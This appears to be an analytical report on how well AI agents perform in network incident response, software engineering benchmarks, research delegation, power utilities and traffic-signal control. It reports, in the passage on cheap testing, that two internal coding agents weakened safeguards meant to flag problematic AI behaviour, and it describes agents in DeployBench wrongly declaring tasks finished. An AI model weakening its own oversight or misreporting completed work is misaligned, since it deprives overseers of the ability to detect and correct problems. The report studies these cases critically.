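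Real incidents mattered more for testing BiAn than for building it. The researchers trained the small models that summarize alerts and check for anomalies on artificial alerts, which they generated from the statistics of real ones and labeled with GPT-4. Lessons from past incidents added only about four points in the prompt experiment. BiAn drew on operators' experience mainly through their written procedures.

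BiAn can't isolate devices by itself, which limits the damage from its mistakes. If it could, and its replay accuracy held in live use, it would isolate the wrong device in about nine of the 202 incidents each week. Wang and colleagues think most such mistakes would be tolerable, but they never tested a version that could act by itself.

There is better evidence that the advice has to be easy to check. RCACopilot gave operators a category of cause, which left them to search the monitoring data for the faulty device, and they were slower with it than with BiAn. *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (Mitra, 2026) describes a similar experience at Meta, where the first version of an agent gave confident recommendations based on incomplete evidence and engineers learned to ignore it. They began using the agent once it had to link every conclusion to a specific query and its result.

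Explanations can also mislead. When Wang and colleagues asked BiAn to explain its answers, its accuracy stayed the same but its scores became more lopsided, shifting, for example, from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A wrong first choice would therefore look more certain. The operators rated most explanations as at least somewhat helpful, but the study doesn't report how often they rejected a wrong first choice, so it's still unknown whether trained staff catch BiAn's errors.

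BiAn's published success is also limited as evidence, because Alibaba employees built the tool and helped to evaluate it, and companies rarely write papers about tools that their staff abandoned.

### Figures from Meta and Microsoft

Meta's engineers use a framework called Confucius to build network-management tools from several cooperating language models. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the framework has been in operation for two years and has more than 60 applications. It works with the company's existing methods for validating network operations. These figures show that engineers find the framework useful enough to build on, but they don't measure how often its advice is right.

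The October 2026 paper on Diviner, which looks for the causes of failures in the systems that rank and recommend content, has more informative numbers. Unlike BiAn, Diviner is a full agent, in which a lead model plans the investigation, sends questions to other models and changes the plan as evidence arrives. It only gives advice, as BiAn does.

Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the incidents that could be scored and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. These rates are much lower than BiAn's 95.5%, but Diviner does not have a list of six candidates to choose from, and the cause may lie in software, data, settings or hardware. Its success at finding exact causes ranged from 55% for infrastructure, hardware and network faults to 25% for faults introduced by experiments. A language model scores the answers against the cause that engineers established afterwards.

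Incidents took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation when engineers had Diviner's help, with a 95% interval of 45.7% to 57.9%. That interval covers only random variation. The comparison was not randomized, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that incident types, staffing and monitoring may also have differed between incidents with and without Diviner.

A rough calculation suggests that Diviner may not account for all of the 52% reduction in incident times. Suppose that only the 60% of incidents with useful advice became faster, and that they would otherwise have taken as long as the rest. Their times would have to fall by about 87% to produce the overall reduction. That is a large drop for an agent that helps only with diagnosis, since engineers may still have to repair data or retrain a model. Engineers' estimated effort before mitigation was also only 15% lower.

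The 52% reduction comes from groups of incidents for which specialists had written custom instructions. In the other groups, the reduction was between zero and 10%. This may mean that expert knowledge makes the agent useful, as the researchers suggest. StructureClaw's engineering instructions had a similarly large effect. But the Alibaba teams that wrote instructions may also have been improving their work in other ways.

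Mitra, who co-wrote the Diviner paper, gives figures for what is probably the same system. The median time from detection to mitigation fell from about 9.5 hours to 3.8 hours. The agent's first hypothesis was correct about 40% of the time and matched a senior engineer's first hypothesis about 80% of the time. If both figures describe the same incidents, the agent and the engineer shared a wrong hypothesis in at least 40% of them, so the engineers' first hypotheses were right at most 60% of the time. Checking whether the agent agrees with an engineer is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether it found the actual cause.

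At Microsoft, agents also carry out repairs. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, reports that agents in a production cloud network resolved more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help, in minutes instead of hours. They took unnecessary action in less than 5% of cases, and none of those actions affected customers. That error rate excludes cases where a device needed repair but the agent chose the wrong repair.

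Malik doesn't give the number of incidents. A chart shows how the agents performed relative to rule-based automation on six dimensions, but Malik doesn't say what share of the same incidents such automation would resolve. Alibaba's ordinary rules already repair 92% of the anomalies on its network, so a resolution rate above 90% for familiar faults doesn't show that a language model was necessary.

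| | BiAn, Alibaba Cloud | Diviner, Meta | Network agents, Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Advises | Advises | Carries out repairs |
| Success rate | 95.5%, right device ranked first in replay | 45%, exact cause in live incidents | Over 90%, resolved without human help in familiar categories |
| Time measured | Start of investigation to cause | Detection to mitigation | Creation of the incident to verified resolution |
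| Reported change in time | 20.5% shorter | About 52% shorter | Minutes instead of hours |
| Compared with | Manual work on the same incidents | Incidents without the agent's help | Earlier handling by people |

These systems can't be ranked by their success rates, because each rate counts a different kind of success. Their time savings aren't comparable either. Only Diviner's measure includes repair time, so a perfect diagnosis could cut BiAn's measured time to almost nothing while Diviner's still came to hours.

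None of these operators describes an outage or loss of data caused by an agent, though a company has little reason to publicize one. Mitra recounts a large outage in December 2024 that began when a configuration change spread routing errors across all of Meta's regions. Mitra argues that an agent could have reduced days of recovery to a 15-minute investigation and a targeted rollback. Meta could test part of this claim by replaying the saved alerts, but a replay wouldn't show whether the rollback would have come in time. Engineers tried a rollback during the outage, and it failed because the routing was already inconsistent. They also switched off the self-healing systems in case automatic repairs made the damage worse.

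## Software engineering: passing tests, merged code and time saved

The operators in the previous section published little about how often their tools were right. Software development has a much fuller record, because researchers can easily rerun a program's tests, ask its owners to judge a change, and time developers at work. If a company claims that its agent can resolve 60% of the problems that users report in a program, it might mean that 60% of the agent's changes pass the tests, that the program's owners would accept 60% of them, or that developers get more done with the agent. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

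### How SWE-bench scores a change

Open-source projects usually keep their code in a public repository. A user describes a fault or a missing feature in an issue, and a developer proposes a code change in a pull request. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then merges the change or asks for revisions.

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, turns these records into test tasks. Each task comes from an issue that developers have already resolved in one of 12 Python projects. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, which is what a maintainer would see, as the research institute Epoch AI explains. After the agent submits its change, a program runs two sets of tests:

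- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything else.

The agent can't see the tests, and it solves the task only if all of them pass.

Developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, not every possible one. One issue is a request for pylint, a program that checks Python code, to read type hints (notes on what kind of value a variable holds) when it draws diagrams. The hidden tests call a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentions. An agent that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails.

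OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of them, with three reviewing each task, and the 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified. Many of those were still flawed. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the issue didn't specify, and in 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't mention.

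That makes 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved all the tasks except these would score about 84%. But by April 2026 the best score was 93.9%, according to a co-creator of SWE-bench in the Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. That agent must have passed at least 50 or so of the flawed tasks. It may have guessed some of the hidden requirements, but it probably also remembered some solutions from training. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks, so it must have seen those tasks in training.

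OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Leading models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The flaws were present throughout, so they can't easily explain the rise by themselves, but they make both scores hard to interpret.

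### What maintainers would merge

Even perfect tests would show only that a change works, but a maintainer also has to look after the code for years. A March study by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used the same tasks and the same agent-written changes but replaced the tests with human judges.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects: scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (software testing). They reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for 95 tasks, including 265 changes that had passed the tests. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). The maintainers accepted each change or requested revisions, as in their normal work, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review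 more lenient than usual.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human changes, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68. An agent with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the test score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points lower without it. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Both sides of the comparison used the same changes, so the difference comes entirely from how they were judged, which is the reward gap.

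The adjusted figure's standard error is too small, because METR left out the uncertainty in the 68%. That acceptance rate is based on only 47 human changes, so the true rate could be from about 55% to 81%. Over that range, the gap would still be large, at roughly 16 to 30 points.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some changes passed the issue's tests but didn't solve the problem it described. Others solved the problem but broke other code. The least serious refusals were about quality, such as wordy code or disregard for the project's conventions. The changes refused for quality resemble the working but disordered Simulink models described earlier.

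The mix of reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its test-passing changes didn't solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many changes that would previously have failed the tests failed only on quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. Test scores rose about 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but this trend is fragile and mostly disappears if the comparison includes only the best model at each date.

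METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code, because each agent had one attempt, while a human developer usually revises a change after the first review. Better instructions about a project's conventions would probably prevent many of the rejections.

Newer models still struggle to meet maintainers' standards. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) uses criteria that maintainers wrote to decide whether they would merge a change. A change that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These are weighted scores over many criteria, so they don't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of Opus's changes. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it isn't a neutral tester.

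FrontierCode 2.0, the stricter version of the test, separated the models much better than version 1.1. Grok 4.7 was 7 points behind Opus 5.5 on 1.1 and 17 points behind on 2.0, so a buyer who looked only at the easier version would have seen little difference between them.

### Do developers finish sooner?

An agent's change saves time only if requesting, checking and correcting it takes less time than writing the code by hand. METR tested this in early 2025 with a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers still believed AI had made them faster, according to the commentary *METR's developer productivity research* (2026).

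The slowdown result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much since. It surprised METR at the time, partly because the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. METR now thinks the slowdown is slightly less surprising, because maintainers would reject some of the code that passes the tests.

METR started a second trial later in 2025. In February 2026, it reported separate results for developers from the first trial and for new recruits (METR, 2026).

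| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Time for a task that takes an hour without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes |

Both of the later intervals include zero. Averaging the two results, weighted by their precision, gives a saving of about 6%, with an interval from a 16% saving to a 5% loss. The evidence that something changed between the trials is stronger, because the result for returning developers differs from the early-2025 result by just over two standard errors, if the two are treated as independent.

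The second trial had a serious selection problem. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and wouldn't risk being assigned to do so. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. If AI halves the time for three of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other seven, it saves 15% overall. But if the developer withholds those three tasks, METR will measure no saving.

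*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, found speedups from 5% to 25% depending on the context. An overall estimate of 20% came from assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. METR, quoted in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the trial is only very weak evidence of how much.

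Asking developers how much time AI saves them doesn't solve the problem. Some report very large speedups, but METR warns that such estimates can be quite unreliable. In the first trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish tasks without human help for the company's own researchers in their daily work. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Estimated success also varied widely by type of work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25%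 of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

Researchers chose which tasks to delegate during their normal work, so these tasks weren't a random sample of research work. For an earlier report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI judged success by having an AI agent classify the outcome of each task. The agent also estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

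The company updated the method for the November comparison, so figures from the two reports shouldn't be combined. The words "without human help" matter because, according to the September report, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, and this could have a large effect on the success rate. For example, suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving-code tasks. If a researcher gives it only serving code, its overall rate is 25%. If monitoring later makes up 39% of the tasks, the overall rate rises to 46% although the agent is no better. The September report lists monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January. The agents almost certainly improved as well, but the published rates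 don't show how much of the doubling came from each cause.

Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can matter just as much. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks have clear outcomes, and the agent succeeded at 46% of those, or about 28. Its true success rate across all 100 could be anywhere from about 28%, if every uncertain task failed, to about 68%, if every one succeeded.

A success rate of 46% can still save a lot of time. Let T be the time a person needs for the task, p the agent's success rate, and c the time the person spends on writing the request and checking the result. If a failed attempt is useless and the person has to do the whole task, the expected time with the agent is

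c + (1 − p) · T

Delegation saves time on average only if c, the time spent requesting and checking, is less than p · T, the success rate times the time the task takes without delegation. For a three-hour task, the limit is about 83 minutes at a success rate of 46% and 45 minutes at 25%. At the 46% success rate, with half an hour of requesting and checking, the researcher needs 2.1 hours on average instead of 3, a saving of 29%. The saving is larger if a failed attempt leaves something useful and smaller if the researcher doesn't notice the failure.

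OpenAI's researchers value the agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would hypothetically trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access. Researchers also complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". Running time measures activity rather than results, and the hypothetical trade is a self-report, which is a concern because self-reports from METR's developers were misleading in 2025.

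A measure closer to results is how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR estimated in November that they were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI notes that this wasn't a controlled experiment, that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the gains may not extend to research with less clear goals. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure.

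### Faster alone, slower in the full model

A test can measure the right quantity and still mislead because it starts from the wrong conditions. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) describes an agent that rewrote a convolution layer, the part of an image-recognition model that slides small filters across a picture. The new code was substantially faster than the old when tested alone, but it made the full model slower.

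The cause was the contents of the processor's cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. The processor has to fetch everything else from slower main memory. The isolated test gave the layer newly created random inputs, which weren't in the cache. In the full model, the inputs were already there because the preceding layer had just produced them.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose the old code takes 10 microseconds to calculate and 30 to fetch its inputs from main memory. The agent's version cuts fetching to 15 microseconds but raises calculating to 15. In the isolated test, the total falls by 25%, from 40 microseconds to 30. In the full model, where fetching from the cache takes 2 microseconds either way, the total rises by 42%, from 12 microseconds to 17.

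Zeng and colleagues describe two other ways code can pass an isolated test but fall short in the full model. A program may read slightly beyond the end of its data. In a small test, the neighbouring memory is often readable and nothing goes wrong, but the same mistake can crash the full model. Code can also speed up only one phase of a language model's work. For example, processing the user's prompt faster may not speed up the phase in which the model writes its reply, one token at a time.

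Their remedy is to accept a change only after running it inside the real model. An agent first searches for promising code with quick isolated tests that use recorded inputs. The system then inserts each candidate into the model, checks the output, times the whole workload, and keeps the candidate only if it saves a set minimum amount of time. Across ten language models, the average speedup was 3.91 times on one type of graphics processor and 6.98 times on another, measured against PyTorch's ordinary mode, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. The agent's code was competitive in some settings and slower in others when compared with code that experts had tuned by hand for attention, a central operation in most language models.

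### Agents that stop too early

In June, *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could install software and everything it depends on, using the code behind 51 research papers from 2008 to 2025. The agent gets the paper, its code and an almost empty Linux machine, and has 10 to 60 minutes, depending on the task, to make one of the paper's experiments run. Some tasks need graphics drivers, others need a custom operating-system kernel, and some involve old code that no longer works with current tools.

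After the agent finishes, a hidden program runs a shortened version of the experiment and checks the output. One task concerns AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models to new tasks. The program trains a model for three steps on 64 examples and looks for a new file that one of AdaLoRA's two main components writes. An agent that only installs the package and confirms that it loads will fail. Wang and colleagues checked that their own installation script passes on all 51 tasks, so every task is possible.

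GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 51.0% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 47.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 27.5%, Grok 4.20 at 11.8% and GPT-5.4-Mini at 7.8%. Newer models would probably do better. The models' ranking depended on the field. Codex did better than DeepSeek on the 25 AI software tasks (52.0% against 32.0%) but worse on the 19 computer-systems tasks (52.6% against 63.2%), though these differences are imprecise because there were so few tasks.

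Of the 181 failures, 102 happened because the agent wrongly decided it had finished. The agents had usually run their own check first, but it tested something easier than the paper's experiment, or something different from it. If the agents also ended all 74 successful runs themselves, they were right that the job was done in only 74 of 176 cases, or 42%.

The instructions may partly explain the failures. The researchers told every agent to set up the software, run "a simple test" and write a summary, and an agent that checked whether the package loads had arguably done that. It would be easy to repeat the test with instructions to run the paper's experiment before stopping. This would show how many of the 102 failures came from poor judgment and how many from an ambiguous request.

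Giving agents more time might not help much with these failures. GPT-5.4-Mini's failed runs were shorter than its successful ones (5.8 minutes on average versus 10.2), mostly because it stopped early. Failed runs used more tokens than successful ones with every model, though, so many of the other failures involved a lot of unproductive work.

### Which lessons depend on cheap testing

Zeng and colleagues could try each candidate in the real model and discard it if it was slow. This remedy depends on software being easy to test, and a utility can't try every switching plan on its grid. But the underlying problem also applies to grids. A switching plan that works in a study of a mild spring morning may overload a line on a hot afternoon, just as the convolution code worked only with an empty cache. An operator would have to identify which starting conditions matter and then reproduce them in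 a simulator.

The case for delegating work to an agent that fails half the time depends on cheap failure as well. The earlier formula counts only the time a person spends, which is reasonable if someone notices each failure before it does harm. Suppose a fraction q of tasks ends in a failure that nobody notices in time, and each one costs D hours to put right. Delegation then pays only if

c + q · D < p · T

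In the example of a three-hour task with half an hour spent requesting and checking the agent's work, the agent saves about 0.9 hours per task. If one task in 100 leads to an unnoticed failure that takes 200 hours to repair, repairs average 2 hours per task, which is more than the agent saves. A damaged transformer or a district without power could cause far greater losses.

Software changes aren't always easy to reverse either. Developers can restore an earlier version of the code in seconds, but that doesn't undo what the faulty version did while it was running, as the repairs to live services showed. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. Restoring a safeguard doesn't reveal any problems it missed while it was weakened.

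The tendency to stop too early is unrelated to whether actions can be reversed. In the power-grid search described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also ended its study early and missed both infeasible outages. DeployBench caught such mistakes because its researchers had decided in advance which experiment would prove that the job was done. Grid planners can also set the requirement in advance, for example by listing the outages a study must cover before an agent may report that it has finished.

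METR struggled to find people who would work without AI, and the same could happen in any profession. Before introducing agents, a utility that wants to know whether they save its engineers time should measure how long the work takes without them. Once engineers rely on the agents, too few may agree to work without them for a comparison.

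## Electric utilities and traffic control: what is in use and what has been measured

Utilities have started to use AI, but most of the systems they describe in public don't seem to be agents that choose their own next step. News reports use the term "AI" for at least four types of system. A forecasting or image-recognition model estimates things like tomorrow's demand or whether a tree is too close to a line. A document assistant reads and checks paperwork. A study-running agent operates engineering software, as the agents tested on model grids did. A controller changes equipment settings.

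These systems also differ in authority. Some only inform people, some recommend actions, and some act on their own. A system's type doesn't determine how much authority it has. For example, a simple forecasting formula can switch off a customer's water heater automatically, while a powerful language model may only draft letters that an engineer rewrites.

### Forecasts, photographs and paperwork

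According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade-press articles, utilities use deep learning to forecast demand and weather, manage vegetation near power lines and coordinate customers who can cut their consumption. The editor's introduction discusses language models mainly for what they might do later. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections and spotting equipment problems early. The New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone images of vegetation. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities also use AI to rank maintenance jobs.

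Forecasts are unusually easy to check in real use. A utility that predicts Tuesday's demand on Monday knows by Wednesday how wrong it was, so it collects hundreds of live measurements a year at almost no cost. Planning studies are rarely tested this way. An agent might conclude that the grid could survive the loss of two particular lines, but those lines may not fail together for decades. A utility's good experience with forecasts is therefore weak evidence of how well agents run planning studies.

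### Applications to connect to the grid

Before a new power plant can connect, the grid operator has to check its technical data and study whether its output would overload lines or disturb voltages. This process is called interconnection. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 US states and Washington, D.C., has a long queue of applications to connect. In April 2025, PJM (2025) announced that it would work with Google and Tapestry, Google's grid-software project, to help with planning. POWER Magazine reported that the tools would automatically take in applications and verify their data, and would combine separate grid-model databases into one platform.

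A year later, PJM was using a Tapestry tool called HyperQ to help review application data (PJM, 2026). More than 800 projects had applied in the first cycle of PJM's reformed process, and by August PJM had accepted more than 700 (*Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle*, 2026). PJM planned to evaluate HyperQ's effect throughout the cycle, so it didn't yet have a final measurement.

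HyperQ is best classed as a document assistant that informs PJM's staff. ENR's *Grid Operator PJM Interconnection Aims Changes to Speed New Capacity Adds* likewise describes it as automated document review, along with an "intelligence" platform for interconnection. A document assistant can still affect later engineering decisions. If an application lists a plant of 150 MW, the tool could record it as 105 MW. If the nearest line has room for 120 MW, every later study based on the recorded figure will find that the plant fits, even if the study is otherwise correct, although the plant would overload the line.

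PJM will find it hard to measure the tool's effect from processing times alone because it also changed its rules. Officials expect the process to take less than two years, partly because of Tapestry's tools. But developers must now show control of their site and make financial commitments before they enter the queue, which discourages speculative projects and could also shorten it. A better test would be to have staff check a random sample of applications without seeing HyperQ's results, then compare how many errors staff and HyperQ each found and how many correct entries each wrongly flagged.

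Other interconnection projects have released even less detail. Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM and Duke Energy, a large US utility, are finding success in streamlining parts of the process, but it doesn't express that success as a measured error rate or a number of days saved. Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (3 December 2026) reports that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for interconnection planning. Much machine learning involves no language model, so this project may not use one.

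Through its Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy is paying for AI tools that would help to run the grid, shorten interconnection studies and give control-room staff real-time advice (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). These tools would need very different tests, because an engineer can rerun a doubtful interconnection study the next day, but an operator may have only minutes to judge real-time advice. The funding shows which tools the department wants to develop but is not evidence of how well they work.

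| Operator or programme | Task | Type of system | Authority | Stage in late 2026 | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | Review of application data | Document assistant | Informs | In use | Evaluation under way |
| Duke Energy | Part of interconnection | Unclear | Unclear | Apparently in use | None known |
| ERCOT and MIT | Interconnection planning | Machine learning | Unclear | Joint project | None known |
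| Genesis Mission | Operations, studies and operator support | Several | Unclear | Funded | None known |
| National Grid | Freeing grid capacity for large customers | Planning tool (GridCARE) | Unclear | In use | None known |
| New York Power Authority | Vegetation management | Image recognition | Probably informs | In use | None known |

PJM decides which projects enter its process and is also evaluating its own tool. For the other interconnection projects, it isn't clear who measures the results or signs off on the output. None of the systems in the table is clearly an agent that runs studies, like those tested on model grids, so we can't tell from their use whether high scores in those tests carry over to real grids. To compare simulated and real performance, a utility would first have to run such an agent on its own cases and record the agent's errors.

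### New York asks utilities what they use

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, ordered electric, gas and water companies to list every use of AI in their operations. It gave them 60 days, until about 16 November. The companies must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted governance frameworks. The inquiry relies on what companies report about themselves, although Utility Dive called it an audit in its headline.

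The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year and say whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI. National Grid said it would provide the inventory. The commission's concerns include invented output, configuration errors, cyberattacks and systems that stop working when conditions change.

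The commission's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people, which includes both demand forecasts and controllers. Classifying systems as classical or generative doesn't sort them by risk, because a classical model can operate equipment and a generative one may only summarize complaints. For each system, the most useful extra question would be what happens if nobody reviews its output. A system acts if its output would still close a valve or put a plan into effect, and only informs or recommends if nothing would happen.

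Self-reported lists can also be incomplete. A separate policy required New York's state agencies to list their own AI systems, but the list published last December omitted several high-profile programmes, according to Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). Utilities could easily make similar omissions, for example if a software supplier adds a language model to a product they already use.

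Besides knowing that an AI system exists, a utility needs to be able to check what it did. One expert told Wilden that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgement, not a finding of the New York inquiry, so we can't use it to estimate what share of utilities have the problem. But the complaint is plausible, and a utility could easily test for the problem by picking 20 past AI outputs at random and asking its engineers to trace each one back to the data behind it.

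Suppose an agent recommends taking a line out of service and another line then overloads. The agent may have read an old case file, removed the wrong line from the model or misread a correct result. The utility can tell which happened only if it has saved the case file, the version of the model, the agent's instructions, its tool calls and their results, and any changes the engineer made before approving the plan. Without these records, the utility also couldn't run a replay test like Meta's to measure a sim-to-real gap later.

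### A language model that controls traffic lights

Road traffic has the closest thing to a language-model controller tested both in a simulator and on live equipment. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model with 3 billion parameters, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It reads a text description of an intersection, including how many vehicles are waiting or approaching in each lane, and chooses which directions get a green light.

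The model learned in two stages. In the first, it received a reward each time it made the choice that traffic experts had approved, in 3,000 recorded situations. In the second, it controlled a simulated network of 16 intersections and received higher rewards for shorter queues and waits. It can also send messages to neighbouring intersections, for example to warn that an ambulance is coming.

In the simulator tests, the model chose the next signal every 20 seconds, after 15 seconds of green and 5 seconds of yellow and red. It had four options, such as a green light for north–south traffic going straight. None of them lets crossing streams of traffic go at the same time, so a bad choice can cause delay but shouldn't send cars into each other's path.

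Zou and colleagues ran the model on five one-hour traffic records from the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou, without training it on those roads. On average, travel time was about 36% lower than with fixed-time signals, which repeat the same cycle regardless of traffic. It was only about 4% lower than with MaxPressure, a simple rule that gives the green light to the directions with the greatest pressure from queues. Waiting time was about 21% lower than with MaxPressure, though half of that reduction came from a single record.

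A simple rule was therefore much harder to beat than the fixed cycle, just as a simple rule was hard to beat in the search for double outages on the test grid. Conventional reinforcement-learning controllers were also competitive. When Zou and colleagues trained one of them, Advanced-CoLight, on the test roads themselves, it had lower travel times than Traffic-R1 on three of the five records, but Traffic-R1 had lower waiting times on all five.

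Some of the simulator figures need checking before anyone relies on them. Zou and colleagues report travel times for five conventional controllers after training on the test roads and after training elsewhere. In 24 of the 25 cases, the two times differ by a whole number of seconds. On the first Jinan record, for example, Efficient-CoLight's times are 263.16 and 663.16 seconds. In separate simulations, the digits after the decimal point should match in only about one case in a hundred. Zou and colleagues don't explain the pattern, which may come from an error in preparing the tables. Until somebody reruns these tests, they are poor evidence that conventional controllers fail on unfamiliar roads. The pattern doesn't involve Traffic-R1's own times, but it is a reason to repeat those tests as well.

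The researchers also gave the model written descriptions of accidents, school traffic and other incidents. Its choices matched the traffic managers' responses 85% of the time, compared with 88% for a Qwen2.5 model 24 times its size and 93% for DeepSeek-R1. Some disagreements may be harmless, because the managers themselves responded differently to similar accidents. But at 85% agreement, an operator would have to correct or at least question about one response in seven.

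### Six weeks at ten intersections

The live test took place at ten connected intersections in the commercial centre of a large, unnamed Chinese city. They serve more than 55,000 drivers a day. For six weeks, the city alternated weekly between human operators and the new system. The researchers measured queues from 16:00 to 19:30 on weekdays, excluding public holidays.

With Traffic-R1, the average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3 (9.3%) and the maximum queue fell from 50.3 to 48.1 (4.4%). Daily staff time fell by about 75%, from a little over two hours to a little over half an hour. Zou and colleagues give more cautious figures in the abstract, where they report average queues more than 5% shorter and half the workload. They largely repeated this abstract when they published the paper at a conference in July 2026.

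Alternating the systems by week was a good choice because a gradual change in traffic, such as the approach of winter, would affect both about equally. But each system ran for only about three weeks, and the paper gives no margin of error or weekly figures. There are 20 ways to choose three weeks out of six, so even if the system being tested made no difference, it would get the three weeks with the shortest queues about one time in 20. If traffic varies mainly from week to week, for instance with the weather, the evidence can't be much stronger than that.

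The abstract also says Traffic-R1 "manages signals", which suggests more independence than it has. Regulations and safety rules made full live control infeasible. On ordinary days, a conventional forecasting program uses the previous 30 days of data to predict the next day's traffic. Traffic-R1 then drafts a timing plan, which experts at the traffic authority review and approve. The model adjusts signals in real time only during incidents, under expert supervision. At peak hours, every plan must include a pedestrian crossing phase.

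Traffic-R1 therefore only recommends plans for routine traffic, and it acts as a controller only during incidents. The forecasting program, the language model and the experts together produced the shorter queues. The paper doesn't report how often the experts changed a plan. If they changed one plan in fifty, most of the credit would probably belong to the software, but if they rewrote half of them, the shorter queues would be weak evidence about the model. The paper also doesn't report how many incidents the model handled live or how well, so there is no measured result for the part of the test in which the model had the most authority.

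### Why the two results don't form a pair

| | Simulator | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 12 intersections in Jinan, 16 in Hangzhou | 10 intersections in an unnamed city |
| Model's routine task | Choose the next green light from current traffic | Draft the next day's plan from a forecast |
| Human control | None | Experts approve plans and supervise live changes |
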